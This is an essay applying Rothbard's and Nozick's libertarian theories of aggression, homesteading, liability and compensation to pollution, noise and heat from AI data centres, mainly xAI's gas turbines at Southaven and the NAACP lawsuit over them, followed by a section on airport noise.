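# Pollution, waste heat and blocked sunlight under the non-aggression principle

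## The non-aggression principle and the physical effects of AI industry

Libertarianism is a family of political theories according to which the law should protect people's control over their own bodies and property and do little or nothing else. Many libertarians sum this up in the non-aggression principle, under which a person may use force only against someone who has begun to invade another's person or justly held property. The principle forbids assault and theft, and it also forbids governments from stopping conduct that invades no one's person or property.

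AI industry, meaning the data centres that train and run AI models and the power plants that supply them, has physical effects on people who never agreed to them. It burns gas, makes noise and gives off heat. In some proposals for the far future, its solar collectors would catch sunlight on its way to the Earth. Libertarian theory permits those effects that are not invasions, but libertarians disagree about what an invasion is.

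### Self-ownership and homesteading

The theory begins with self-ownership. In *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, the philosopher Peter Vallentyne (2011) divides control over a thing into parts. The owner has a claim that nobody else use the thing without consent, a liberty to use it without asking anyone, and a power to let others use it. Self-ownership means having these rights over oneself. A surgeon therefore needs the patient's consent, and a boxer can consent to being hit. Owning a thing does not permit every use of it. A man who swings his own bat at someone's head does wrong because the head belongs to the other person.

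Things outside the body start out unowned, and people come to own them by homesteading, which means being the first to use them. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982), the economist Murray Rothbard derives the whole system of property from self-ownership and homesteading. The first owner of a thing may sell it, give it away or leave it to his heirs, and the next owner's title is as good as his.

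It is hard to say how much of a resource its first user should own. Nozick asked whether an astronaut who clears a plot on Mars owns the plot, the planet or the uninhabited universe, but, as Vallentyne notes, he gave no answer. Rothbard answers that the first user owns the "technological unit", which is as much of the resource as that kind of use requires, and that experts in the industry should settle its size. American land law set the unit at 160 acres, which was far too small for ranching on dry prairie. Rothbard rejects the old common-law maxim that a landowner owns everything above his soil up to the heavens, because a farmer who works the ground is not using the sky. He thinks the farmer owns only the lower zone of air that he needs to make full use of his land.

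Rothbard was the leading advocate of individualist anarchism in the later twentieth century, and he criticized even a state that only protects rights. He did not think homesteading should be limited for the sake of latecomers.

Robert Nozick, a Harvard philosopher, wrote *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) after meeting Rothbard, to show that a minimal state could respect everyone's rights, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* recounts. Unlike Rothbard, he lets people take unowned things only if this leaves nobody worse off, and he allows some boundary crossings in return for compensation.

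Left-libertarians such as Vallentyne accept self-ownership but hold that natural resources belong to everyone in some equal way. They disagree with both men about what a person who takes more than an equal share owes to the rest, and the disagreement becomes large when the resource is the atmosphere or sunlight.

### Physical integrity and market value

Rothbard insists that an invasion must be "concrete and physical". He gives the example of a razor blade seller whose business loses much of its value when a competitor introduces a better, Teflon-coated blade that prevents cuts. In Rothbard's view, the competitor has harmed the seller, but the seller has no claim against him. The value of the seller's property is only what other people are willing to pay for it, so a right to that value would be a right to their money. His right is to the physical integrity of his property, which losing customers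 does not violate.

Rothbard holds that a suitor who loses his fiancée to a rival is harmed, but his rights are not invaded. He says the same of a person whose reputation suffers from slander, since a reputation consists of other people's opinions. But someone who spits in a stranger's face commits a battery even though he does no lasting damage. Harm is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an invasion.

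Under Rothbard's rule, some common complaints about data centres fail, though this application is an inference and not something he wrote. An owner whose house loses value because buyers dislike living near a windowless warehouse is in the position of the razor-blade seller. So is a household whose electricity bill rises because a data centre bids for the same supply. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in April 2026, new demand can raise prices where supply is tight and lower them where there is spare capacity. Neither change is an invasion. A libertarian might well object if a regulator forced households to pay for the data centre's power lines, but the objection would be to the regulator's use of force. A complaint about the hum of the cooling fans does not fail for the same reason, because the sound enters the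 house.

For Rothbard, saying that an act is not aggression means only that no one may use force against it. He thinks lying and ingratitude are wrong, and he leaves others free to shun people who are guilty of them. A town that dislikes a lawful data centre may likewise refuse to sell land for it.

Benefits to others do not excuse an effect that violates someone's rights. Nozick treats rights as side-constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his reason is that people lead separate lives, so a larger gain to one person does not make up for a loss to another. An AI company therefore cannot defend such a violation by pointing to the diseases its models may cure.

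Philosophers dispute whether self-ownership rights are absolute. Vallentyne imagines that one hair from a person's head would yield an antidote for a thousand dying people. Absolute self-ownership forbids anyone to take the hair without consent, which he finds hard to believe. Nozick left open, in a footnote, whether rights give way when the alternative is a moral catastrophe. In Vallentyne's terms, an act infringes a right when it crosses a protected boundary without proper authorisation, and violates the right only if the crossing also lacks a conclusive justification. Someone who justifiably infringes a right will usually still owe an apology or compensation.

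### The legal terms

Libertarians borrow most of their working vocabulary from the common law, the judge-made law of England and the United States. Most of the examples below are adapted from Rothbard's essay, which relies heavily on the legal scholar William Prosser.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary crossing | An effect of one person's act that enters another's body or property without consent | A radio signal passes through a stranger's house |
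| Trespass | Physical entry onto property | A man fells a tree across his neighbour's boundary |
| Nuisance | Interference with the use of property by smoke, noise, heat and the like | A rolling mill keeps the people next door awake |
| Easement | A limited right to use or affect something one does not own | A telephone company keeps its wires over a farmer's land |
| Injunction | A court order to stop an act | A court orders a pharmacist to stop pounding a mortar against the wall of a doctor's consulting room |
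| Damages | Money that a court orders a wrongdoer to pay for harm | A railway pays for the orchard that its smoke has blighted |
| Strict liability | Liability for harm caused, whether or not the person was careless | A man shoots at his attacker, hits a bystander and must pay the bystander |

Trespass is unlawful in itself, while a nuisance is normally grounds for a suit only if it does some damage beyond merely crossing a property boundary. It therefore matters whether smoke or heat counts as trespass or nuisance, and Rothbard changes the distinction in his conditions for pollution suits.

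Rothbard defends strict liability against the more usual standard, negligence, under which a person who acted reasonably owes nothing. In an American case of 1896, a shopkeeper threatened by a mob shot a plainclothes policeman who was coming to help him. The jury found for the policeman, but the appeals court reversed the verdict because the shopkeeper's mistake was reasonable. Rothbard sides with the jury because the policeman had attacked nobody and would himself have been within his rights to shoot first in self-defence. Under strict liability, an AI company that invades its neighbours' property could not escape liability by showing that it had installed the best available filters.

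The choice between an injunction and damages determines whether the victim or the polluter decides if the pollution continues. The economists Ronald Coase and Harold Demsetz argued that, if bargaining costs nothing, resources will be used the same way whoever holds the right. Suppose a railway's smoke does $100,000 of damage to an orchard, and a device that stops the smoke costs $80,000. If the farmer has a right to clean air, the railway buys the device, because that is cheaper than compensating him. If the railway has a right to emit smoke, the farmer buys the device, because that is cheaper than losing his crop. If the device cost $120,000, neither would buy it, whoever held the right.

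Rothbard replies that the farmer may love his orchard so much that only $1 million would make up for its loss. With an injunction, he can hold out for that sum, and the railway will have to stop. If the railway holds the right, the farmer can't raise that much to buy it out, and the smoke continues. So who holds the right determines what happens to the orchard as well as who pays. Rothbard also denies that efficiency is a neutral standard for assigning rights. I think his reply succeeds against the claim of indifference, which is the part that matters for pollution, because people value their lungs and homes above the market price.

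Not everything that crosses a property boundary without permission is aggression. If it were, broadcasting would be aggression, because radio waves pass through everyone's house and body without permission. Rothbard permits radio waves because they do not interfere with anyone's use or enjoyment of what they own, but he would ban them if someone proved that they cause disease.

### Adding matter, adding energy and intercepting

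The physical effects of AI industry differ in a way that matters for a rule against invasion. The classification below is based on physics and does not come from Rothbard or Nozick.

Some effects add matter, as when a gas turbine puts soot and nitrogen oxides into its neighbours' air and carbon dioxide into everyone's. Others add energy, such as noise from fans that reaches a bedroom or heat from a cooling system that warms the street. In both cases something moves from one person's property to another's, so a court can at least trace a path from the defendant to the plaintiff. Both kinds also have a long history in nuisance law. The list of nuisances that Rothbard quotes from Prosser includes smoke, dust, gas, vibration, loud noise, high temperature and excessive light.

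Blocked light is the hardest case for the non-aggression principle because it exposes two different meanings of physical integrity. Suppose a man builds a high wall on his own land, and the plants in his neighbour's greenhouse die for lack of light. The wall sends nothing across the boundary but stops light from crossing it. The builder has done no wrong if integrity means that nothing may enter the greenhouse without consent, but he has if it means that nobody may cause a physical change there. With soot or noise, the two meanings nearly always lead to the same judgment.

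The second reading counts too many acts as aggression. A shopper who buys the last sack of flour causes a physical change in the family behind him in the queue, who go hungry, yet no libertarian calls him an aggressor. To count building the wall as aggression but not buying the flour, one has to show that the greenhouse owner already had a right to the light.

Homesteading might give a gardener a right to continued sunlight, and Rothbard's treatment of radio is the nearest model. Someone who broadcasts on an unused frequency comes to own that signal as far as it travels, even over other people's land, and a landowner who disrupts it commits a wrong. Unlike the broadcaster, who made his signal, the gardener only receives sunlight that nobody made. The light also reaches him at a slant, through air that may belong to his neighbour or to no one. The dispute is over whether long use of something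 that arrives by itself can create a right to keep receiving it.

### The present scale

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA, 17% more than the year before. That is an average draw of about 55 gigawatts, and about 1.7% of world consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* gives as 28,600 terawatt-hours. In April 2026 the agency projected that data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects about 1,000, as Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. That would be an average draw of about 114 gigawatts.

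AI accounts for only part of this, since data centres also store files and run websites. The IEA reports that consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025 and expects it to triple between 2025 and 2030. Total data-centre consumption rose by about 70 terawatt-hours in 2025. If consumption at other data centres did not fall, that 50% growth means AI-focused centres used at most about 210 terawatt-hours that year, or 43% of the total. If consumption at the others grew by 9%, the annual rate that the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projected in 2025 for conventional servers, AI-focused centres used about 120 terawatt-hours, or a quarter. Both figures are only rough estimates of AI's share, because ordinary data centres run some AI as well.

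The pollution that a data centre causes for people beyond its property depends on the source of its electricity. Kitson reports that by 2030 natural gas should supply around 60% of the electricity for data centres in the United States and coal nearly half in China, while renewables should cover around 70% in the European Union. Nearly all of the electricity becomes heat whatever its source, and that heat is concentrated. The IEA compares the heat output of a single rack of AI servers to that of 30 domestic gas boilers.

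Most data centre operators would rather draw power from the grid, which keeps the smokestacks off their sites. But grid connections are slow, so American developers have begun to build gas-fired plants on site. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States. Because a data centre's load swings sharply and must always be met, developers have to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the load requires.

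## Turbine exhaust and Rothbard's test for pollution

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs its own gas turbines to power its Colossus data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee. Some people live close enough to hear the turbines. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation with members in the area, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution. Rothbard thought that such laws were themselves aggression. Under his theory, the neighbours could bring a different kind of lawsuit, which would be much easier to win over noise or a foul smell than over an invisible gas.

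### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI set up its first Memphis data centre in 2024 in an industrial park, near factories and a gas-fired power plant, as Fortune (2025) reported. To get it running quickly, the company installed as many as 35 turbines without permits in Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood, according to the Mississippi Free Press. After protests it obtained permits for some of them.

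Colossus 2 is also in Memphis, but its turbines are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), an xAI subsidiary bought the site in July 2025 and had three turbines there on 1 August and 27, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts, by early January. By June 2026, Meyer, a lawyer on the NAACP's side, counted 59 turbines operating without permits (*Community health is at risk as Trump admin defends illegal xAI pollution*, 2026). Mississippi regulators have approved a permit for 41 turbines at the plant, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*.

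The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, 580 tons of carbon monoxide, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde. Nitrogen oxides irritate the airways and help form smog, fine particles aggravate asthma and heart disease, and formaldehyde is a carcinogen. A later Tom's Hardware report, *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, gives alleged emissions of over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* puts the plant half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, though Floodlight found an asthmatic woman whose family home is directly across the street.

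In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator told xAI that it needed no permit because the turbines sat on trailers and would stay for less than 12 months (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). In June 2026 the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit, and Mississippi's governor wrote to the court of "vital state and national interests" (Route Fifty, 2026, *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit*).

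In October Judge Debra M. Brown let the Justice Department join the case but refused to let it end the suit (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The department has also filed its own claim against the NAACP, according to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026). On 30 October the judge denied xAI's motion to dismiss and held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" exempt from permits, but she did not decide whether xAI had broken the law.

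### Rothbard's six conditions

In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, Rothbard allows the victim of air pollution to obtain damages and an injunction, provided that:

1. the polluter has not already homesteaded an easement, meaning a right to emit that he gained by emitting before anyone developed the land around him;
2. people can see or smell the pollution or, if they can't, the plaintiff proves that it did harm;
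3. the plaintiff bears the burden of proof;
4. he proves strict causation, from what the defendant did to what he himself suffered;
5. he proves it beyond a reasonable doubt; and
6. he holds liable only the people who actually did the deed.

Rothbard died in 1995 and wrote nothing about data centres, so the verdicts on xAI below come from applying his conditions and are not his own. They rest largely on allegations that no court has tested.

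### Pollution that people can sense

Parking a car on a stranger's lawn is a trespass, which is unlawful even if it does no damage. The law traditionally treated smoke and fumes as nuisances, which were unlawful only if they did some damage. The usual reason for the difference was that smoke, unlike a car, is not a solid object.

Rothbard keeps both rules but divides the cases differently. The car is an invasion because the owner cannot use the space it takes up. Radio waves cross the lawn too, but they do not interfere with his use of it. Rothbard's test for interference is whether a crossing affects the owner's senses.

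Under this test, visible smoke and foul smells are aggression in themselves, like the car on the lawn, and any illness they cause only adds to the damages. Invisible, odorless gases and particles are treated like radio waves, which are lawful until someone proves they do harm. A federal court had suggested that the entry of gas could now count as trespass because scientific instruments can measure it. Rothbard disagrees, since instruments can detect many things that interfere with nobody.

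People can't sense most of what makes turbine exhaust dangerous. Natural gas burns without black smoke, and Scientific American describes the exhaust at Southaven as a shimmer in the heat above the stacks. Carbon monoxide has no colour or smell. Fine particles are too small to see individually, and nitrogen oxides are normally too dilute to colour the air by the time they reach a house.

Nitrogen oxides later react with other chemicals to form visible smog, which Rothbard's rule treats as an invasion without proof of harm. But the plaintiff must prove which part of the smog is xAI's, and he can't trace it miles from the stacks, where the exhaust has mixed with fumes from cars and factories. He could trace the exhaust near the stacks, but it is invisible there.

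The neighbours have a better case over smell. MLK50 (2025) interviewed a woman in Boxtown who noticed an unusual smell when she opened her windows one morning. The magazine feature *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* describes another resident, aged 28, who had her first severe asthma attack in 15 years while smelling gas, an odour that had begun drifting into the neighbourhood about a year earlier. If the smell came from the turbines, xAI committed aggression against both women, and the second need not prove that it caused her asthma attack unless she wants damages for it. But an oil refinery also operates in the area, so both would still have to prove where the smell came from.

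Noise is the clearest invasion at Southaven. An NAACP member, a nurse who lives less than a mile from the turbines, hears them indoors and wears earplugs to sleep. Scientific American reports that a $7 million sound wall does little to muffle the drone. Rothbard counts noise as a nuisance only when it is excessive. He admits that the word is vague and endorses the courts' rule that the noise must cause physical discomfort to a person of ordinary sensibilities. Noise that regularly keeps people awake at home surely meets that standard.

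Route Fifty reports that residents have brought a separate suit over the noise, complaining of lost sleep and lower property values. xAI and SpaceX have asked the court to dismiss several of the claims, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*. For Rothbard, the lost sleep is the valid complaint. The fall in property values would give the residents no claim on its own, for the same reason that the razor-blade seller has none. It might still count towards damages once they had proved a physical invasion, since he accepts that courts may award damages for emotional harm caused by one.

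The sensory test tracks annoyance better than danger. People can smell a bakery, which harms no one, but they may not notice carbon monoxide before it kills them. The test also rewards polluters for the wrong improvements. If a factory owner installs a filter that removes soot and odour but lets nitrogen oxides through, his neighbours are in nearly as much danger as before, yet under the test he stops being an aggressor until one of them can prove an injury.

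Rothbard's test is also hard to reconcile with his view that an invasion need not cause harm. Spitting in a stranger's face is a battery even if it does no damage, so it is odd that lodging particles in his lungs is not. Rothbard could answer that the person who is spat on feels it, whereas the particles interfere with nothing until they injure the lungs. Proof of harm would then be evidence of interference, not an extra requirement. This makes his position consistent, but it means that someone who inhales the particles cannot object until he is ill.

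### Proof beyond a reasonable doubt

American courts decide most civil cases on the preponderance of the evidence, so a plaintiff wins if his claim is more likely true than not. Rothbard would require the criminal standard in every case. He argues that a judgment for damages is also coercion, and that a court 51% sure of its verdict is barely doing better than chance. In his view, a court should do nothing when the facts are uncertain, because letting an aggressor escape is better than committing aggression against an innocent man.

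He also requires causation of the plain "A hit B" kind and does not accept statistical correlation as proof. In his example, lung cancer is more common among smokers, but many smokers never get it and some non-smokers do, so he concludes that the correlation cannot establish guilt. The scientific part of this argument is weak, because a cause need not always produce its effect or be the only thing that can. Car crashes cause deaths, for example, even though many people survive them and many others die without being in one. He has a better point about individual cases, since a court can know that smoking causes lung cancer without knowing what caused a particular patient's tumour.

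Rothbard quotes the legal scholar Milton Katz on what this means for pollution. A plaintiff with emphysema has to prove that the defendant polluted the air in the plaintiff's home and, separately, that the pollution caused the disease, rather than cigarettes or something else.

Neighbours of the Southaven plant could probably prove the first part. The NAACP's lawyers obtained aerial thermal photographs showing at least nine of the 18 turbines then on site running on 31 October 2025. Air monitors and wind records could help show where the exhaust went. The second part is much harder to prove because the area already had too much ozone before the turbines came, and ProPublica reports that pollution from nearby industrial plants was already triggering asthma in Memphis.

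An example shows how hard the test is to meet. Suppose a town has 100 hospital admissions for asthma a year, and a new power plant raises the number to 110. Even if everyone agrees that the plant caused the extra ten, each patient can show only a 1 in 11 chance that he is one of them. If pollution multiplies the number of cases by R, and each case is equally likely to be one of the extra ones, the chance that pollution caused any given case is (R − 1)/R. The ordinary civil standard then requires R to be more than 2. If "beyond a reasonable doubt" means 95% certainty, R must be at least 20. Outdoor air pollution rarely doubles the rate of a common disease, and Rothbard would reject a purely statistical case anyway.

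The NAACP's members would therefore lose under Rothbard's rule on invisible pollution, at least on the facts alleged so far. They say they worry about their lungs, spend less time outdoors and invite relatives over less often. One couple, who live five and a half miles from the turbines, have talked about leaving a house that has been in the family for more than 20 years. Their fears may well be reasonable, but Rothbard requires an injury that the plaintiff can trace to the defendant.

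### Who was there first

Rothbard considers even pollution that people can see or smell lawful if the polluter has homesteaded an easement. If a factory owner sends smoke over empty land and someone later builds a house there, the factory owner may continue to emit as much smoke as before, but not more or a different kind. One American court held that a telephone company with an easement for its poles could add two wires because they took up no additional space. An early English court held that an easement for moving carts did not cover driving cattle. Rothbard approves of the first ruling and uses both to show that an easement has limits.

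Courts have mostly refused to recognise such easements for pollution, and Rothbard's main example is *Sturgis v. Bridgman* (1879). A doctor bought land in 1865 next to a confectioner (Rothbard mistakenly calls him a pharmacist) who used a mortar and pestle in his business. In 1873 the doctor built a consulting room there, and he later sued over the vibrations. The court granted an injunction, reasoning that the confectioner could not have gained a right against the doctor during years when the doctor had no legal means of stopping him. Rothbard argues instead that the confectioner had homesteaded the right to make the vibrations, because they interfered with nobody when they began, and that the doctor should have built his room elsewhere.

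This is harder to reconcile with property rights than Rothbard suggests. Homesteading gives people title to unowned things, but the doctor already owned his land. The confectioner could have gained a right over that land only if the doctor's title did not yet include freedom from vibration. Rothbard could say it did not, because a man owns only as much of a resource as he uses, and the doctor was not yet using the quiet. But then someone who buys a field and saves for ten years to build on it may lose the right to quiet to whoever makes noise first.

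Rothbard contrasts *Sturgis* with a New York case, *Bove v. Donner-Hanna Coke Co.* (1932), in which a woman tried to shut down a coke oven across the street from her house. The court refused because she had voluntarily moved into an industrial district. Rothbard calls the court's words exemplary and treats the case as one of coming to the nuisance, meaning that the plaintiff moved to a place where the pollution already existed. But she had lived there for several years before the coke company arrived, and the site of the ovens was a hickory grove when she built her house. The court decided against her because of the character of the district, and even in the passage Rothbard quotes, it describes her as knowing that "factories would increase in the future".

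So *Bove* does not support Rothbard's rule. Under a true homesteading rule, the plaintiff should have won because her house was there before the oven. The older factories had gained easements through their smoke, but only for their own emissions, so those easements did not cover the oven.

The difference matters in Memphis, where xAI could use the reasoning in *Bove* to defend its first site. It could point to the refinery, the factories and the older power plant as evidence that the people of Boxtown already lived in an industrial area. That defence fails under Rothbard's own rule. The refinery may have an easement for what it has long emitted, but xAI arrived in 2024 and would need its own. It could buy land with an easement that the previous owner had homesteaded, but the easement would cover only the kind and amount of pollution that owner had emitted.

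xAI is plainly the newcomer in Southaven. The first turbines arrived in August 2025, and Floodlight describes a house across the street that has been in one family for generations. The owner has emptied the house and given up her plan to retire there.

Under Rothbard's test, the claim of someone who moves in later depends on whether the property was developed before the pollution began. Someone who buys a house built in 1990 should acquire the seller's claim along with the title. Someone who builds on an empty lot in 2027 would have to accept whatever xAI was already emitting over the land, but could still object to turbines that the company added afterwards.

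| What reaches the house | House built before August 2025 | House built later on empty land |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excessive noise | Aggression | Lawful up to the level that existed when the owner built |
| A smell or visible haze that the owner can trace to the plant | Aggression, without proof of harm | Lawful up to the level that existed when the owner built |
| Invisible nitrogen oxides, fine particles or carbon monoxide | Aggression only if the plaintiff proves that they harmed him | Lawful up to the earlier level, perhaps even if they do harm |

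The last entry is the most doubtful. An easement is a right over land, but people own their bodies whatever land they stand on. An adult who builds a house beside a power plant may accept the risk to his lungs, but a child later born there has not. Rothbard does not discuss this, and nothing in his account of homesteading explains how a company could acquire a right to injure people who did not yet exist.

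### Who did it

Rothbard rejects vicarious liability, the rule that employers must pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. He thinks courts adopted it because employers have more money. He also denies that a company can commit a wrong: "a 'corporation' does not act; only individuals act". He does hold employers liable for anything they directed an employee to do.

Rothbard's view of liability gives xAI's managers little protection, because the company planned to run the turbines. The NAACP is suing both xAI and MZX Tech, the subsidiary that owns the site, and it cites an email in which an xAI vice-president told the regulator about the company's plans to build the plant. Rothbard would want the suit to name the people who gave the orders. If a technician had switched off a pollution control against instructions, the technician alone would be liable for the extra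 exhaust, even though only his employer could pay.

Rothbard is less strict about car exhaust. He says that roads would be private in a libertarian society, and that neighbours could sue a road's owner for the fumes that drift off it, even though the drivers burn the fuel. This seems to conflict with holding only the doer liable, unless letting cars onto the road counts as a deed. If it does, a landowner who lets someone else run turbines on his site is liable too. The turbine maker would not be liable, since Rothbard says that a car manufacturer is not responsible for what the buyer emits.

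The NAACP attributes the decisions at Southaven to people. But software could decide when each turbine starts, and a future plant might be run entirely by an AI system. If only individuals act, and software is not an individual, a company might argue that nobody polluted the air. Such a case can fit into Rothbard's theory in two ways.

One option is to treat the software like a force of nature. Rothbard agrees with the common law that a landowner is not liable when rocks fall or weeds spread from his land. The other option is to treat it like a gun. A man who shoots at an attacker and hits a bystander is liable for the wound, although he didn't mean to hit the bystander. The gun is the better comparison because someone installed the software and connected it to the turbines, whereas nobody set the rocks falling. Whoever put the software in charge is the one who acted, even if it runs the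 turbines in a way he forbade. Under strict liability, it doesn't matter that he didn't foresee what the software would do.

That makes an owner more exposed to liability for software than for staff. An employee who disobeys becomes liable himself, but when software disobeys, the owner stays liable unless he can show that the software was a person responsible for its own acts. For a believer in self-ownership, that would also mean he had never owned it.

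### Why Rothbard rejects the Clean Air Act

The NAACP does not have to prove in its suit that anyone has fallen ill. Under the part of the Clean Air Act that applies in Southaven, a company needs a permit to build a plant that could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year. To get one, the company must show that the plant will not raise air pollution above federal limits, and it must install the best available controls. The NAACP says xAI fitted equipment to remove nitrogen oxides on only 14 of the 27 turbines, all of them smaller models. It wants the court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for violations.

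Rothbard objects to permit rules altogether because they apply to people before they have invaded anything, and he holds that force is legitimate only against a proven aggressor. He compares such rules to a building code. In his view, the buyer of a house that collapses should be able to sue the builder for all his losses. A code also imposes costs on every builder whose houses stand up, and when a house that passed inspection collapses, the courts often excuse the builder because he followed the rules. Rothbard concludes that every such statute or regulation itself invades the property of people who have done nothing wrong.

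For the same reason, Rothbard would give no weight to most of what the parties in Mississippi are arguing about. A turbine's exhaust affects the neighbours' lungs in the same way whether or not the turbine sits on a trailer. The regulator told xAI by letter that it needed no permit, but neither that letter nor the permit for 41 turbines would protect the company from a neighbour who could prove an invasion. The governor's appeal to national interests would also fail, since Rothbard criticises a Georgia court that in 1919 excused pollution "indispensable to the progress of society". The Justice Department could not end a neighbour's suit either, because he thinks that only victims, or people to whom they have passed their claims, may bring or drop a case.

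The building comparison is incomplete because a buyer whose house collapses can see the damage, identify the builder and sue, whereas the evidence needed to sue over an invisible gas may never exist. A permit rule avoids this problem because it limits what leaves the stack, which engineers can measure, and doesn't require proof of harm to a particular person. Rothbard would answer that convenience does not justify force against someone whose guilt nobody has proved. Whether a serious risk can itself count as aggression is a separate dispute, which bears on proposals to make AI companies pay in advance.

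### Caplan's objection

Rothbard had taken a much harder line nine years before the essay, in *For a New Liberty* (1973), where he wanted courts to "enjoin anyone from injecting pollutants into the air". He dismissed complaints about the cost by comparing them to the argument that abolishing slavery would make cotton more expensive. He expected technology to solve the problem, and listed the gas turbine among the "nonpolluting engines" that might replace the petrol engine.

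Discussing the book on his blog Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan thinks that Rothbard moved from one untenable extreme to another. Taken literally, the 1973 position forbids breathing and talking, since people breathe out carbon dioxide and send sound waves at others without permission. If Rothbard replies that a breath is too trivial to count, a factory owner can say the same of his emissions, and libertarian principle gives no clear way to decide between them. Caplan argues that Rothbard's 1982 conditions undo the ban in practice. If a million people pollute at once, no victim can prove that any one of them injured him, so all of them can pollute without being held liable. Caplan concludes that pollution is a matter of degree, and he does not think tradable pollution permits are so terrible.

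Rothbard's sensory test partly answers this. It explains why breathing is permissible without appealing to what is reasonable, because nobody can perceive a stranger's carbon dioxide. But people can hear a conversation next door, and Rothbard permits it only because it isn't excessive. He therefore relies, for noise, on the kind of judgment that Caplan says he cannot avoid.

The charge of impunity is also too broad. It applies to car exhaust, where thousands of people each add a little, and most of all to carbon dioxide, but not to a single large plant that keeps its neighbours awake. Anyone whose house was there before August 2025 could sue under the 1982 conditions and have a good chance of stopping the turbines altogether, whereas a permit would let them run with better filters.

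Rothbard's defenders can also accept this drawback. One reader of Bet On It replies that a right can be absolute even though enforcing it is expensive and some violations will always go unpunished. The alternative is to let officials decide how much pollution is acceptable, and polluters can bribe officials. How governments behaved at Southaven gives this some support, though nobody there has alleged bribery. The state told xAI that it needed no permit, and the federal government tried to stop those who disagreed. But a judge applying the same statute has so far let the NAACP's case continue, whereas Rothbard's conditions would have ended it at the start.

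Caplan's objection is strongest against pollutants that people cannot sense, even when they come from one plant. In the asthma example, it is certain that the plant injured ten people but not which ten, so Rothbard's rule lets the polluter pay nothing. Rothbard demanded strict proof to protect the innocent from coercion, but that reason does not apply to a plant known to have injured people.

Rothbard's own system may contain a remedy, though he did not propose it. He allows victims to transfer their claims to others. If all 110 patients sold their claims to one buyer, the buyer would own the claims of the ten real victims and could sue for ten injuries without identifying them. Rothbard might object, since he asks for a causal link between specific invaders and specific victims, but the polluter would pay only for the harm he had done. The buyer would still need better evidence than a correlation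 to prove that the plant caused the extra cases. The method also works cleanly only if nearly every patient sells, because if half of them refused, the buyer would not know how many of the ten real victims' claims he owned.

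## Airport noise and Nozick's rule of compensation

Aircraft noise enters the houses around an airport and lowers their market value. Rothbard would let a single owner obtain an injunction against excessive noise if the houses were there first. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick lets the flights continue if the people who gain from them would be willing to pay enough to cover the neighbours' losses, and says they should actually pay.

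Nozick discusses the airport in a chapter on whether a right forbids other people to cross a boundary or only obliges them to pay for crossing. He counts an act as forbidden if the law punishes whoever does it as well as making him compensate the victim. He thinks the law should forbid some crossings and only require compensation for others.

### Full and market compensation

Full compensation leaves the victim no worse off, by his own preferences, than he would have been if the other person had not acted. Nozick assumes victims take reasonable precautions. If noise costs a homeowner $50 a month, but curtains costing $10 a month would cut the loss to $20, the airport owes him $30 a month whether or not he buys the curtains.

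Market compensation is the price the two sides would have agreed on beforehand. Suppose an airport would pay up to $100 to have planes fly low over a garden one evening, and the gardener would accept as little as $40. Any price between the two makes both better off, and together they gain $60.

| Price | Gardener gains | Airport gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $40 (full compensation) | $0 | $60 |
| $70 (an even split) | $30 | $30 |
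| $100 (the most the airport would pay) | $60 | $0 |

Nozick knows of no theory that identifies the just price within this range. He says the best way to find the market price is to let the two sides bargain.

Even the lower figure may be hard to establish. Nozick points out that an owner who knows what others would pay for a thing may come to value it at that price. If the gardener learns that a film crew would pay $90 for a quiet evening there, he will no longer accept $40 from the airport.

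He also rejects the suggestion that full compensation is enough when someone damages property as a side effect and does not use it to make something. His reason is that people buy and sell places to dump unwanted effects. An airport that sends its noise into a garden is using the garden as a dump, so by this reasoning it owes the gardener more than $40.

### Why payment does not excuse every crossing

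If the law permitted every boundary crossing in return for full compensation, the person who crossed would always keep the whole gain. Nozick thinks this is unfair, but he is more interested in the objection that some acts frighten people even when they know they will be fully compensated.

Nozick allows the law to punish assault even if attackers always compensate their victims, because nobody compensates the other people who were afraid of being attacked. A man who hears that someone slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think that person lucky. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do," he will spend the month jumping at noises behind him. People don't feel the same dread about a stranger who might borrow their car and pay for the inconvenience.

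The philosopher David Sobel objects to the argument from fear in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership* (2012). Libertarians hold that passers-by may leave a man to die in a well. People might reasonably fear such a death, yet no libertarian thinks passers-by owe them anything for that fear. Sobel concludes that fear cannot turn a permissible act into a violation of rights. Nozick can accept that conclusion, because he applies the argument only to acts that cross a boundary, and leaving a man in a well crosses none. He uses fear to help decide whether the law should punish a crossing or charge for it.

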